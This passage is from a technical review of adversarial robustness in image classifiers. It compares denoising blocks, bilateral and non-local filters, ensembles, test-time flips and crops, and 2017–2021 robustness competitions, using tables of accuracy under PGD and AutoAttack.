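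The previous record under the 10-step attack was 27.9%, set by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, and the new record was 27.8 points higher. The plain ResNet-152, without denoising blocks, achieved 24.6 points of that gain through better adversarial training and a different network. The denoising blocks added the other 3.2 points, slightly more than the gain from replacing ResNet-101 with ResNet-152.

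The 3.2-point lead was still there, at 3.4 points, after 2,000 attack steps, so a short attack does not explain it. If the filters had merely slowed the search, the longer attack should have narrowed the lead. The filters are differentiable, and the attacker computed gradients through them.

The clean accuracies make it less certain that the blocks work by removing adversarial noise. The blocks raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.0 points, almost as much as under attack. From clean images to the 2,000-step attack, the plain network lost 23.1 points and the denoising network lost 22.7. Under ordinary training, the blocks added only 0.17 points to a baseline of 78.91%. One explanation that fits all these numbers is that the blocks make adversarial training easier, perhaps by suppressing some of the noise in the training examples, and the network then does better on both clean and attacked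 images.

### Is it the filter or the extra layers?

A denoising block also adds parameters, and a larger network is usually more robust. To separate the filter's effect from that of the extra parameters, Xie and colleagues trained a "null" version of the block that keeps the 1×1 convolution and the residual connection but has no filter. It has the same number of parameters as a block with a mean filter, a median filter or dot-product non-local means. They also tried adding four ordinary ResNet blocks.

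The mean filter took the average of each 3 × 3 neighbourhood, the median filter took the middle value, and the bilateral filter took an average weighted by similarity, which makes it a local form of non-local means. Under white-box PGD with up to 100 steps, all of these filters beat the null blocks, the ordinary blocks and the plain network. Softmax non-local means did best, marginally ahead of the dot-product version.

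Transfer attacks gave a less favourable result for the simple filters. Xie and colleagues ran the five best attack programs from the 2017 competition at 32/255 and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all five altered versions correctly.

| What they added to ResNet-152 | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% |
| Four null blocks | 44.1% |
| Four blocks with a mean, median or bilateral filter | 43.6% to 44.4% |
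| Four blocks, non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| Four blocks, non-local means, softmax | 46.4% |
| A softmax block after every residual block | 49.5% |

Here the local filters did no better than null blocks, which have no filter. Null blocks added 1.0 point and softmax blocks added 3.3, which leaves about two points for non-local filtering. Placing blocks throughout the network added 6.4 points, and an entry with that design won a 2018 competition. Xie and colleagues reported no null version of that design, so some of the 6.4 points may come from its many extra parameters.

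The rest of the block matters as much as the filter. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy from 55.7% to 52.1% under 10-step PGD, just below the 52.5% of the network with no blocks, and from 45.5% to 36.8% under 100-step PGD. Without the addition, the training loss did not decrease. So filtering helped only when the network could learn how to combine the filtered features with the originals.

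### Untargeted attacks and AutoAttack

All the white-box results so far came from randomly targeted attacks, which are easier to withstand than untargeted ones. Qin and colleagues ran a strong untargeted attack on 1,000 images, using Xie and colleagues' published networks at 16/255 and a pair of ResNet-152s they trained at 4/255.

| Training and test radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack |
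|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Plain | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| 4/255 | Plain | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% |

The network that kept 42.6% accuracy through 2,000 steps of randomly targeted PGD kept only 7.5% here. It still classified 12 more images out of 1,000 correctly than the plain network did. Neither network is robust at 16/255 in the usual sense, and the radius may be too large to be meaningful. Qin and colleagues noticed that the attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes, so a person would see the change too.

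At 4/255 the denoising network was 0.8 points behind. This difference is well within the sampling error, so it does not show that the blocks do harm. They could add a point or two, but a gain of three points is unlikely. This comparison is the most useful evidence for anyone working at 4/255 because both networks had the same training and the attack was untargeted, although it was not AutoAttack.

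The ARES benchmark did use AutoAttack. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested Xie and colleagues' denoising ResNet-152 next to a plain ResNet-152 that they had adversarially trained themselves, on 1,000 images at 4/255:

| ResNet-152 | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, trained at 4/255 | 72.4% | 54.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Denoising, trained at 16/255 | 67.0% | 51.6% | 48.8% | 41.0% |

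This comparison provides very little evidence about whether denoising blocks help or hurt robustness at either radius, because the two networks were trained differently. The plain network leads by nearly six points at 4/255, the radius it was trained for, while the denoising network was trained at 16/255. At 8/255 the denoising network is ahead, as one would expect from the training radii alone. (An appendix to the ARES study gives the denoising network's training radius as 8/255, but Xie and colleagues' own figure is 16/255.) The recipes differ in other ways as well. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained with Mixup, the most helpful addition in their own tests, and did not use random targets.

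In the table, the denoising network's accuracy was 7.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, the largest drop among the 19 adversarially trained networks in that comparison. The plain network's accuracy fell by 2.9 points. The denoising blocks might be obstructing PGD's gradients, but training against random targets could also explain the larger drop, because it seldom prepares a network for attacks that push an image towards the most similar class, as AutoAttack does. Running AutoAttack on Xie and colleagues' plain ResNet-152, which had the same training without the blocks, would help to decide between these explanations.

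### Later modules that alter features

Researchers have since proposed many other add-on modules for adversarially trained networks, most of which suppress or rescale features instead of averaging them. Gonçalves and colleagues compared several in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without a module, the network scored 49.1% under 20-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

| Module | What it does to the features | Gain under PGD | Gain under AutoAttack |
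|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | suppresses non-robust channels | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| CIFS | suppresses non-robust channels | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| FSR | separates non-robust features and corrects them | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| FPCM | rebalances low and high frequencies | +0.8 | +1.9 |
| A3 | rescales channels with a learned mask | +9.5 | +3.0 |

The gain from A3, Gonçalves and colleagues' own module, was two thirds smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. Two of the modules improved the PGD score but made the network less robust under AutoAttack. FPCM, the module closest to a conventional filter, showed the opposite pattern. A gain under PGD alone is therefore poor evidence that a feature module adds robustness. This includes Xie and colleagues' three-point gain, because none of these studies used AutoAttack to compare matched networks with and without denoising blocks.

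### Filtering the image itself

A filter in front of the classifier is simpler to add, but small errors it leaves can grow inside the network. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) compares two neural networks trained to restore the original pixels of attacked images. Under white-box attack, the network that restored the pixels much more accurately led to significantly worse classification accuracy. In the classifier's top layer, the disturbance left after pixel denoising was almost as large as it was without the filter. The paper proposes training the denoiser to restore the classifier's high-level features instead of the pixels.

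That denoiser won the 2017 competition. In Xie and colleagues' test with five attack programs, the winning entry classified 0.04% of images correctly against all five, and 13.4% after they removed the two most damaging. The plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1% in the same test.

Non-local means began as an image filter, and in that form it compares small patches instead of channel values. Aneja, Aneja and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against adversarial attacks on deep convolutional neural networks through nonlocal denoising*, weighted each pair of pixels $p$ and $q$ by

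$$w(p,q) = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(D^2 - 2\sigma^2,\, 0)}{h^2}\right)$$

where $D^2$ is the mean squared difference between the 7 × 7 patches around the two pixels, σ is the noise level and $h$ sets the strength of the filter. Each pixel became a weighted average over a 21 × 21 window.

The study added filtered copies of the training images to the training set, a form of data augmentation. Despite its title, it did not filter the images the classifier had to defend against. On CIFAR-10, under FGSM with a radius of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, a pretrained ResNet-50 lost about 73 points of accuracy without the extra images and about 60 with them. A radius of 0.3 is about 76/255, a change anyone would notice, and FGSM is a weak attack. Comparing losses also favours a network that starts from a lower clean accuracy. The study covers only CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, so it is no evidence that non-local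 means protects an ImageNet classifier.

### Gaussian noise with a bilateral filter

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, make the best recent case for filtering the image. Their June 2026 preprocessor first adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value and then applies a bilateral filter many times:

$$y_p = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_{q} G_s(\|p-q\|)\,G_r(|x_p - x_q|)\,x_q$$

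$G_s$ and $G_r$ are bell curves, and $W_p$ makes the weights sum to 1. A neighbouring pixel gets the most weight when it is close and similar in colour, so the filter smooths surfaces and keeps edges. The noise has a standard deviation of about 46 units on the 0–255 scale, nearly six times the 8-unit radius of the attack.

The argument for combining a denoising filter with random noise is that an attack then has to get past both. The filter shrinks the perturbation, which defeats adversarial examples near the edge of the permitted range but not those close to the original image. The noise moves the attacked image in a random direction, which defeats adversarial examples that occupy thin regions but not those in the middle of a large region.

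Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10. The table shows results for an EfficientNet-B0 with ordinary training, attacked at about 8/255. The last column gives results for a PGD attack that averages its gradients over several draws of the noise.

| Preprocessing | Clean accuracy | APGD | PGD, averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
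| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The filter alone gives almost no protection, but it adds seven to eleven points on top of the noise. Averaging roughly halves the protection. The averaging attack used only two draws per step, whereas AutoAttack's version for randomised models uses 20, so the 18.9% is probably still too high. The best version of the preprocessor, which applied the filter 50 times at test time, scored 47.3% under APGD, against 48.1% for a fast form of adversarial training. Under the averaging attack, the gap grew to nearly ten points (30.8% against 40.3%).

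Stalder and colleagues then put the preprocessor in front of adversarially trained wide ResNets (WRNs), again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Network | AutoAttack, no preprocessor | AutoAttack, with preprocessor | Averaging AutoAttack, with preprocessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 61.6% | 69.6% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
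| WRN-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

The figures in the middle column should not count as robust accuracy, because standard AutoAttack assumes a model without randomness. Under the averaging version of AutoAttack, the gain falls from 9.0 points to 4.1 for WRN-28-4, and from 2.9 to 1.6 for the largest network. The largest network's baseline is also a published figure from a different training run.

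Even the smaller gains may be overstated. AutoAttack's usual version for randomised models omits the nine-target attack, which was used on the networks without the preprocessor. On the ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested, running only untargeted APGD on cross-entropy would have raised the score by more than three points. If Stalder and colleagues used the usual version, the two columns are not directly comparable, and part of a four-point gain could come from the difference in attacks.

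Stalder and colleagues tried their own attack, which computes gradients through the filter with the noise switched off. The preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points at 8/255 under this attack and the three others they plotted. At larger radii, the preprocessor's advantage grew under the other attacks but not under this one. They therefore suspected that the bilateral filter masks gradients to some extent, a problem that has misled evaluators of other front ends many times. Their attack ran for at most 10 steps, so a longer one might find more adversarial examples.

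The only test on ImageNet photographs used ten classes, ordinary training and a radius of about 4/255. Under the averaging attack, accuracy was 11.5% with no preprocessing, 28.1% with the filter, 36.1% with noise and 37.1% with noise followed by the filter. The difference between the last two figures is within the variation between runs, so adding the filter gave no measurable gain over noise alone. The undefended network's 11.5% accuracy also suggests that the attack was weak. This work did not test whether the combination would help an adversarially trained network on all 1,000 classes, and RobustBench would exclude such a network anyway because of the random noise.

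## When does an ensemble of robust networks beat its best member?

An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks into one prediction. It tends to be more robust than its best member when the members are about equally robust and different perturbations fool them. In two studies on CIFAR-10, ensembles of three to five adversarially trained networks scored between three points below and four points above their best member. There is much less evidence on ImageNet. One ensemble test used AutoAttack at 16/255, and another at 4/255 paired a robust network with an ordinary one.

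### Averaging logits, averaging probabilities and voting

Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a husky as either a husky or a malamute. The first column of the table gives each network's husky logit minus its malamute logit. The other columns show the results of three ways of combining the networks.

| Husky's lead in the three networks | Average of the logits | Average probability of husky | Vote |
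|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, −4 | −0.33, wrong | 0.55, right | 2 to 1, right |
| −0.2, −0.2, 3 | 0.87, right | 0.62, right | 1 to 2, wrong |

A single network with extreme logits can outweigh the others in an average of logits. It has less influence on an average of probabilities, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and its confidence has no effect on a vote.

The choice also affects the gradient an attacker can compute. With averaged logits, the gradient of the ensemble's lead is the average of the members' gradients. With averaged probabilities and two classes, each member's gradient is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability for the correct class. That factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.007 for a member with a lead of 5, so the attack mostly follows the gradients of members with $p$ near 0.5.

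AutoAttack is designed for models that output logits. If an ensemble returns probabilities, the attack applies softmax a second time, which with 1,000 classes turns even a probability of 100% into 0.27%. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, warn that this second softmax can mask gradients. They instead return the logarithm of the averaged probabilities, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

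Vote counts give the attacker no usable gradient, so the attacker has to use a substitute, such as the gradient of the summed logits. The measured robustness then depends on how good the substitute is.

### How averaging weakens an attack

Let $m_i$ be the margin of member $i$, meaning the lead of the correct class over a particular rival, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of that margin with respect to the image. If the member is locally linear, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $g_i^\top\delta$. The attacker lowers the margin most by moving every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its gradient. This reduces the margin by $\varepsilon\|g_i\|_1$, where $\|g_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $g_i$.

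Averaging the logits of $K$ members averages their margins and their gradients. The largest drop in the average margin is therefore

$$\varepsilon\left\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} g_i\right\|_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\varepsilon\|g_i\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the average of the drops the attacker could cause by attacking each member alone. The left-hand side is smaller whenever two members' gradients have opposite signs for the same pixel value, because the attacker can move that value in only one direction.

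Take two networks with two inputs each, margins of 0.15 and ε = 0.1:

| | Gradient | Largest drop | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Network 2 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Average of 1 and 2 | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Average of 1 and a network with the same gradient | (1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.05 |

Each network fails alone, but their average withstands the attack. When the gradients are identical, averaging gains nothing.

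Real gradients fall somewhere in between. If their values roughly follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ between members, the drop for an ensemble of K members is about $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}$ times the drop for one member. With ρ = 0.5, that is 87% for two members, 82% for three and 71% for an unlimited number, so most of the benefit comes from the first few members.

An average can also be worse than its best member. Suppose one network has a margin of 0.25 and gradient (1, 1). The attack lowers its margin by 0.2, so it still classifies the image correctly. A second network has a margin of 0.6 and gradient (5, −5), so the attack can lower its margin by 1.0. Their average has a margin of 0.425 and gradient (3, −2). The attack lowers that margin by 0.5, so the ensemble fails on an image that the first network classifies correctly under attack.

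### Separately trained members

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train each network separately or download networks that are already trained. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) did this in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. They used plain adversarial training and several variants with different loss functions. TRADES, for example, also penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its attacked copy. MART puts extra weight on images where the network gives the correct class a low probability. They tested single networks and summed logits with AutoAttack, and votes with an adapted version of it.

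| Three members | Combined by | Ensemble | Best member | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, three times | summed logits | 56.4% | 54.1% | +2.3 |
| MART, three times | summed logits | 55.7% | 54.9% | +0.8 |
| Plain, TRADES and MART | summed logits | 51.9% | 54.9% | −3.0 |
| TRADES, three times | vote | 54.9% | 54.1% | +0.8 |
| Plain, TRADES and MART | vote | 57.3% | 54.9% | +2.5 |
| Best vote among 35 combinations | vote | 59.8% | 57.6% | +2.2 |

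In the third row, a weak member dragged down the average. The plain network scored only 46.9% alone. Of the images that the attack produced against the summed logits, TRADES still classified 65.5% correctly and MART 66.8%, but the plain network only 48.8%. The attack had often fooled only the plain network, whose logits then outweighed those of the other two. Voting removed this problem, because the vote is robust on an image whenever two of the three members are individually robust on it.

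*Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang and Wang, 2022) reports the same problem with averaged outputs, also on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s, each trained by a different method and with more weight given to the more robust ones, scored 46.2% under AutoAttack, two points below its best member. One member scored 54.8% under 20-step PGD but only 31.3% under AutoAttack, so choosing members by their PGD scores is risky. An ensemble of five TRADES networks, trained with different penalty strengths, beat the standard TRADES network by 1.0 point.

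Devvrit and colleagues also measured how similar the members' weaknesses were. They attacked two networks separately and computed the cosine of the angle between the two perturbations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was about 0.48 for two TRADES or two MART networks and 0.24 for two networks with plain training. Under their weaker attacks, a vote of three networks gained about 3 points over a single network for TRADES and MART, and 5 points for plain training. These results fit the derivation, in which less similar gradients give a larger gain, but they cover only three cases.

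The scores for voting are less reliable than those for summed logits. When AutoAttack used the gradient of the summed logits, the vote of three different networks appeared to have 65.2% robust accuracy. Devvrit and colleagues then designed an attack that, at each step, targets whichever still-correct member gives the right class the lowest probability. This lowered the score to 57.3%. The attack is greedy, so a better one might fool two members at once more often and shrink the gain of 2.5 points. The attack used only two of AutoAttack's four components, but in a trial on 1,000 images, the other two broke just one more image.

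The last row of the table also benefits from selection, since it reports the best of 35 combinations. An ensemble gains most when no single member is far ahead. In this combination, the best member, a TRADES network with an extra technique for making the weights less sensitive to change, was well ahead of the other six candidates. Without it, the best vote scored 59.2%, 4.3 points more than the best remaining member's 54.9%.

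### Training the members together

Joint training sums the members' losses and adds a term that rewards differences between the members. This term can compare their predictions, their gradients or the adversarial examples that fool them. Joint training addresses the alignment problem directly, but all members have to train at the same time.

Ensemble adversarial training trains one network on adversarial examples computed on other networks and aims to protect it against transfer attacks. Only that one network classifies images at test time, so despite the name, the method has none of the averaging benefit derived above.

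Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, compared six methods for training ensembles of eight small ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They combined the members in two ways, by averaging their probabilities and by taking the highest probability that any member gives each class. The second way amounts to following the most confident member.

| Method | What it encourages | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, most confident member |
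|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | dissimilar gradients and a smooth loss | 9.1% | 7.7% |
| Synergy-of-Experts | leaving each image to the most confident member | 32.7% | 18.4% |
| ADP | different predictions | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| GAL | dissimilar gradients | 36.8% | 9.3% |
| CLDL | different predictions and gradients | 37.0% | 15.3% |
| DVERGE | resistance to examples that fool the other members | 39.2% | 35.2% |

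Averaging did better than selecting the most confident member for all six methods. When the most confident member decides, an attacker needs to make only one of the eight confidently wrong. Synergy-of-Experts, a 2022 method, is particularly vulnerable because it uses this rule by design. Its accuracy with the rule was 32.5% under PGD and 14 points lower under AutoAttack.

TRS shows that the drop in an ensemble's average margin under attack depends on how large its members' gradients are, as well as how dissimilar they are. Eight fragile networks can therefore still make a fragile ensemble even if they have dissimilar gradients.

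Deng and Mu's own addition generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and assigns each one to a member, usually one that already handles it relatively well. This raised ADP from 35.5% to 40.4%, but added less than half a point to CLDL and DVERGE. A single ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training reached 44.4% in Wang and Wang's tests, more than any of these ensembles. This suggests that a team should try one adequately sized network before eight very small ones, although the ResNet-18 has more parameters than eight ResNet-20s together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training.

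Deng and Mu also proved a theorem about why ensembles help. Adversarial training encourages a network's loss to change only gently with its input, which makes it hard to classify pairs of images that lie close together but belong to different classes. The theorem is that, under certain assumptions, two networks combined have a lower average error on such pairs than one network. The main assumption is that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network gets one image of the pair right with high confidence and the other wrong with lower confidence.

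The theorem applies to two simple fully connected networks. It compares an average ensemble with an average single network, so it does not establish that an ensemble beats its best member. It also counts errors on a fixed set of images, whereas robust accuracy is meant to measure accuracy under the worst perturbation within a radius.

### Averaging weights instead of outputs

Running several networks multiplies the cost of every prediction. Wang and Wang avoided this by averaging the weights of one network over the course of its training, with the same kind of running average that appears in ImageNet recipes. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $\beta_t$ for their shares in the average, which sum to 1, and $\tilde\theta = \sum_t \beta_t\theta_t$ for the averaged weights. For weights close to $\tilde\theta$,

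$$\sum_t \beta_t f(\theta_t) \approx f(\tilde\theta) + \nabla f(\tilde\theta)^\top \sum_t \beta_t(\theta_t - \tilde\theta) = f(\tilde\theta)$$

The last sum is zero by the definition of $\tilde\theta$. One network with averaged weights therefore gives nearly the same output as the average output of all the earlier versions, as long as those versions have similar weights. Networks from separate training runs usually have very different weights, so averaging their weights cannot replace averaging their outputs.

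On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.4% to 51.3%, and a larger network's from 48.2% to 55.7%. Part of the gain may come from the learning rate, which Wang and Wang lowered gradually instead of in sudden steps. They found that averaging stopped helping once the learning rate became very small, because successive versions of the network were almost identical.

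These gains have not carried over to ImageNet, where neither Singh and colleagues nor Liu, Dong and colleagues gained much from weight averaging. Weight averaging may help mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which could be less of a problem on ImageNet because its training set is much larger.

### Averaging over flips and crops

A single network can also form an ensemble by classifying several versions of the same image. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) averaged a network's scores over the original image, its mirror image and slightly shifted crops. The crops are fixed, so the classifier is deterministic and an attacker can compute gradients through every version. The same network classifies all the versions, so no weaker member can lower the ensemble's robustness. The gradients still differ somewhat, because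 a trained network does not treat an image and its mirror image exactly alike.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using multiple versions of each image improved all seven adversarially trained networks tested, by 1.3 to 2.7 points under AutoAttack. For a TRADES network, adding only the mirror image gained 1.7 points, which was most of the 2.4 points gained with eight versions in total.

For ImageNet, Pérez and colleagues used Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 with denoising blocks, at its training radius of 16/255:

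| Attack | Original image only | Several versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 7.9% | 9.3% |
| APGD, targeted | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| FAB, targeted | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Square | 23.8% | 26.3% |
| All four | 4.2% | 6.4% |

The gain of 2.2 points is similar to the gains on CIFAR-10, but the network still fails on almost every image at this radius. The gain also comes from the best set of versions tried. Under a 30-step PGD attack, all 13 sets gave gains of 0.6 to 2.0 points, so selection cannot explain the whole gain. A test at 4/255 on one of the current leading networks would be more informative and require no training.

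Gradient masking does not seem to be the cause of the gain. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, using ten versions of each image left 52.1% accuracy after five iterations of targeted APGD and 51.4% after 100, compared with 49.9% and 48.7% for the original image alone. The lead did not shrink with more iterations, and accuracy fell to almost zero at a perturbation size of 64/255, as it should without gradient masking.

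The versions of an image being averaged over have to resemble the training images. When Pérez and colleagues added a blurred copy instead of a flip or crop, the TRADES network's robust accuracy fell from 53.1% to between 45.7% and 50.2%, depending on the blur. Crops also did harm when training had not included them. A team that wants to average over filtered images would therefore probably have to train on them too.

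### Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one

Some ensembles pair an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one that is more accurate on unaltered images. They aim to raise clean accuracy with little loss of robustness, not to beat the robust member under attack. Bai, Anderson and colleagues take a weighted average of the two networks' probabilities, giving the robust network a weight α of at least one half.

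Under attack, the worst that the ordinary network can do is to put all its probability on one wrong class. That adds $1-\alpha$ to the wrong class. If the robust network gives the correct class a lead of $\mu$ in probability, it contributes $\alpha\mu$ in the other direction. The mixture therefore keeps the right answer whenever

$$\mu \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

for every perturbation within the radius. With α = 0.75, the robust network needs a lead of one third. No such bound exists for mixed logits, because an attacker may be able to make the ordinary network's wrong logit extremely large.

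The method works because robust networks tend to be unsure when they are wrong. On CIFAR-10, a robust ResNet-18 had an average lead of 0.77 on images it still classified correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 0.43 on clean images it got wrong. The ordinary network can therefore correct many of the robust network's mistakes on clean images without overruling its correct answers under attack. In a further version, called adaptive smoothing, a third network chooses α for each image.

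*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) drops the third network. It uses only the ordinary network's top answer and ignores its confidence, which is often very high when an attack has fooled it. It also passes the robust network's logits through a function with three adjustable numbers, which widens the gap between that network's confident and uncertain answers. The table compares these mixtures with their robust members at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and at 4/255 on ImageNet.

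| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Robust member | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.2% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet | Robust member (Swin-L from ARES) | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary member (ConvNeXt V2-L) | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.5% | 58.5% |

On ImageNet, the mixture gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.1 points of robust accuracy. It would rank below its robust member on RobustBench but above it on a plain average of clean and robust accuracy.

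Counting only the top answer leaves no usable gradient for the ordinary network, so a standard attack could give a misleading score. Bai, Zhou and colleagues therefore let AutoAttack use the gradients of a smooth stand-in and tested the resulting images on the real mixture. The stand-in also partly bypassed the function with three numbers. Without this bypass, measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 41.8% to 43.0%, and Square broke 12 images that the gradient-based attacks had missed. With it, Square broke no additional images, which is some evidence that the stand-in worked.

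### One larger network instead

An ensemble of $K$ equal networks takes $K$ times as much computation to run as one of them, and that computation could instead run a single larger network. The table compares gains under AutoAttack, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Change | Dataset | Cost per prediction | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a mirror image to a TRADES network | CIFAR-10 | 2 times | 1.7 |
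| Sum the logits of three TRADES networks | CIFAR-10 | 3 times | 2.3 |
| Average five TRADES networks of different strengths | CIFAR-10 | 5 times | 1.0 |
| Replace Swin-B with Swin-L (Liu, Dong and colleagues) | ImageNet | about 2 times | 5.0 |
| Replace ConvNeXt-B with ConvNeXt-L (Singh and colleagues) | ImageNet | about 2 times | 1.4 |

The rows come from different datasets and training recipes, so the comparison is rough. A larger network usually seems to be the better use of computing power, and it also raises clean accuracy. Swin-L was 3.1 points more accurate than Swin-B on unaltered images, whereas averaging over flips and crops added at most about half a point to the networks in these tests.

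Bai, Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison on CIFAR-10. They trained a single TRADES network with as many parameters as their mixture and about the same compute per prediction, and it did no better than the smaller TRADES network. They suspect the training settings did not suit the larger network. This suggests that larger networks need their own tuning. The result is weak evidence against using a larger network, because it comes from one network trained with settings chosen for a smaller one.

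The choice can depend on how much training each option requires. A larger network needs a new adversarial training run, but using a mirror image or an ensemble of networks released by other teams requires no further training. Ensembling therefore makes most sense for a team that already has the largest robust network it can obtain and still has spare computing power at test time.

Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L from ARES are an obvious pair to try on ImageNet because they have different designs and similar robust accuracy. However, they share much of their training recipe, so their gradients may still be similar. The risk is greater for networks that share weights. Reznik and colleagues found that three of the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench in February 2025 were built on the trained weights of one of these two networks. Averaging the top entries could therefore combine a network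 with a near copy of itself.

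## What have the competitions tested, and what won them?

Three contests for robust classifiers were held in 2017 and 2018. A learned denoiser won one, an adversarially trained network with denoising blocks won another, and an ensemble of adversarially trained networks won the third. A fourth contest, in 2021, ranked attacks instead of classifiers. Scores from the four contests are not comparable because the organisers gave attackers different access to the classifiers and combined the results of the attacks differently. None of the contests used AutoAttack to rank entries.

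| Contest | Test images | Size of the change | Attacker's access | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 5,000 secret photographs, ImageNet classes | 4, 8, 12 or 16/255 | none, not even queries | average accuracy over all attacks | learned denoiser, 95.3% |
| CAAD 2018 | secret photographs similar to ImageNet | limited per pixel | no access to weights | share of images that survive every attack | network with denoising blocks, 50.6% |
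| NeurIPS 2018 | 500 secret photographs, 200 classes | no limit, but smaller is better | predicted class only, 1,000 queries per image | median size of the smallest successful change | three adversarially trained ResNets |
| CVPR 2021 (attacks) | 10,000 from CIFAR-10, 10,000 from ImageNet | 8/255 and 4/255 | white-box | average error rate of 15 classifiers | PGD with many restarts, 51.1% |

NeurIPS, formerly called NIPS, is a machine-learning conference, and CVPR is a computer-vision conference. CAAD stands for Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses.

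### NIPS 2017: an average over 145 attacks

Kurakin and colleagues collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round. Teams submitted their attacks and defences as programs. The organisers ran each attack on batches of 100 images, with a radius drawn at random for each batch, and then ran every defence on the altered images. Attackers could not see or query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

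A defence earned one point for each altered image it classified correctly. The winner scored 691,044 points, which was 95.3% of the maximum, so the maximum was 725,000, or 145 attacks on 5,000 images each. Teams had submitted 156 attacks, but the organisers left out any that did not process all the images. Because all 145 attacks counted equally, even one that cut a defence's accuracy from 95% to 12% would lower its overall score by less than 0.6 percentage points.

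After the contest, the organisers also computed each defence's accuracy against whichever attack hurt it most:

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy against the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
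| 56 | Organisers' best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The entry in 24th place had the highest worst-case accuracy of all 107 defences, 53.6%, and would have won if entries had been ranked by that measure. Even this figure may overstate its robustness, because other attacks may have broken images that the most damaging attack did not.

Many of the attacks were also weak. Of the 156 submitted, 65 were targeted, and the best of these produced the intended wrong class only 40% of the time. A defence earned a point whenever it gave the right answer, so a failed targeted attack usually raised the defence's average score.

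TSAIL, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, trained its denoiser on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, 20 per class. The team attacked these photographs with FGSM and a multi-step version of FGSM, using many networks and combinations of networks, so the training set contained the same general kind of transferred perturbation that other teams were likely to submit. The denoiser learned to predict the perturbation, which TSAIL's program then subtracted from the image.

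The same team won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack took ten steps against the weighted average of eight networks' logits. It followed a running sum of the gradients instead of the latest one:

$$g^{t+1} = g^t + \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x^t)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x^t)\|_1}$$

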